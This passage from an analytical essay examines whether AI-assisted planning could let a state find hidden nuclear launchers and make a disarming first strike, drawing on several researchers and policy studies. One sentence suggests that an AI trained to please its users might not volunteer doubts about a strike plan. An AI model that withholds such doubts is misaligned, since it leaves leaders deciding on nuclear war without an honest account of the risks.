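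*The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, relies even more on production. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that multiply rapidly and make millions of interceptors and billions of drones. Better strategy plays little part in this argument, since a state with that many drones could find most of what it was looking for even if it searched badly.

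*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also expects an industrial lead to win in the end. It argues that a first strike would be too uncertain to attempt even with a large technological advantage, partly because camouflage and decoys are cheap. Nuclear weapons would therefore protect a state for some time. A state with its own AI industry, such as China, could use that time to strengthen its forces. Russia has a large arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, and the essay compares its likely future to the Soviet collapse, which happened without a military defeat. Smaller nuclear powers would be more vulnerable to both economic pressure and a disarming strike. This account of long-term decline is plausible, but it doesn't suggest that better planning could find hidden launchers.

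Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, comes closer to the idea that AI could make existing sensors sufficient in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026). He compares tracking a launcher to the way American insurers follow their customers' cars through a phone app. An insurer can learn from the data where people go, how their driving changes after an hour at a pub, and whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A military program could learn a launcher crew's habits in a similar way and use them to narrow the search.

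Drivers install the insurer's app in return for a discount, so every car the insurer follows carries a working sensor. An attacker usually lacks this advantage, because launcher crews have good reason to leave their phones behind. Bracken's list of what makes tracking possible includes phone hacking, cyber operations, drones and sensors in space, as well as AI. In this account, AI mainly complements equipment by making it more useful. Bracken also expects each advance to produce a countermeasure, and warned in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that states might respond to better tracking by building more nuclear weapons.

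The RAND study doesn't fit neatly into either group. Burdette and colleagues recommend that American forces use AI to support mass and deception, among other things. Mass means producing more drones, and deception mostly reduces the need for protection against drones. Neither recommendation assumes that a better planner could find what the sensors missed.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, take seriously the possibility that AI could get much more out of existing data. They told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and that rivals might not notice a sudden improvement in processing them. They still think deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, and defenders have many cheap ways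 to add uncertainty. Their main reservation is that if AI improved much faster than states could adapt, a rival's arsenal might be vulnerable for a time.

This reservation applies to judgment as well as to data processing, but a backlog of unread photographs helps only until software has extracted everything useful from it. After that, further progress depends on new photographs. If the old ones show launchers entering a forest but not where they come out, the attacker still has to search the forest.

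### Believing the plan in advance

A leader has to decide whether to launch a disarming strike before anyone knows whether it will work. Lalwani asks how a president would react if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

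Tests could build confidence in parts of the plan. To be 95 per cent sure that a step fails less than once in 100 attempts, an attacker needs about 300 successes in a row. To be as sure that it fails less than once in 1,000, the attacker needs about 3,000. The United States could hide trucks in its own mountains and have the software search for them thousands of times, but this would show only how well the software finds trucks that Americans have hidden. If Chinese crews used a method that no American had thought of, many launchers could survive at once, and the tests would not have revealed this weakness beforehand.

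Simulations have the same weakness. As Fearon observes, they rest on many assumptions, and AI might improve them without anyone being able to tell whether it had. A leader who has seen a program give good advice on many smaller decisions in other fields may trust it on this one, even though none of those decisions tested whether it could locate the launchers.

Good judgment might therefore make an attack look less attractive. Suppose a staff calculates that it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, which gives an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all. A more careful planner might allow for a 10 per cent chance that the list is missing a launcher, which would lower the estimate to 74 per cent. The planner might also notice that all the positions came from a single source. Military staffs under pressure to offer the president an option don't always volunteer such doubts,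 and an AI trained to please its users might not either.

Better planning could still make war more likely even if it fell far short of making a complete disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy says American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, which is close to Kroenig's view. On that view, a leader who already expects a nuclear war might think an attack worthwhile even if it would leave some enemy weapons intact.

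Suppose a leader fears that a rival is about to fire 100 warheads, and cares only about how many of them land. If striking first would leave the rival with 20 to fire back, a first strike reduces the expected number that land when the chance of a rival attack is above 20 per cent. If a better plan would leave only 5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Real leaders would also care about killing millions of people and about starting the war, so their thresholds should be much higher, but a better plan would still lower them.

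Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, emphasises that states act on what they think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Software is hard to inspect from outside, so a government could fear that a rival had a planning advantage when it didn't, and put its own forces on hair-trigger alert. The Modern War Institute notes that uncertainty about the nuclear balance might discourage a first strike or encourage an arms race.

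An attacker with an advantage in planning would face a dilemma over whether to reveal it. Pimpale points out that a state might get a rival to give in without a fight by showing that it could win a nuclear war. This could work for a state with thousands of new interceptors, because the rival could see them and might be unable to match them. But if the advantage lay in knowing the rival's habits, revealing it would give the rival a reason to change them, starting by moving its launchers out of garrison.
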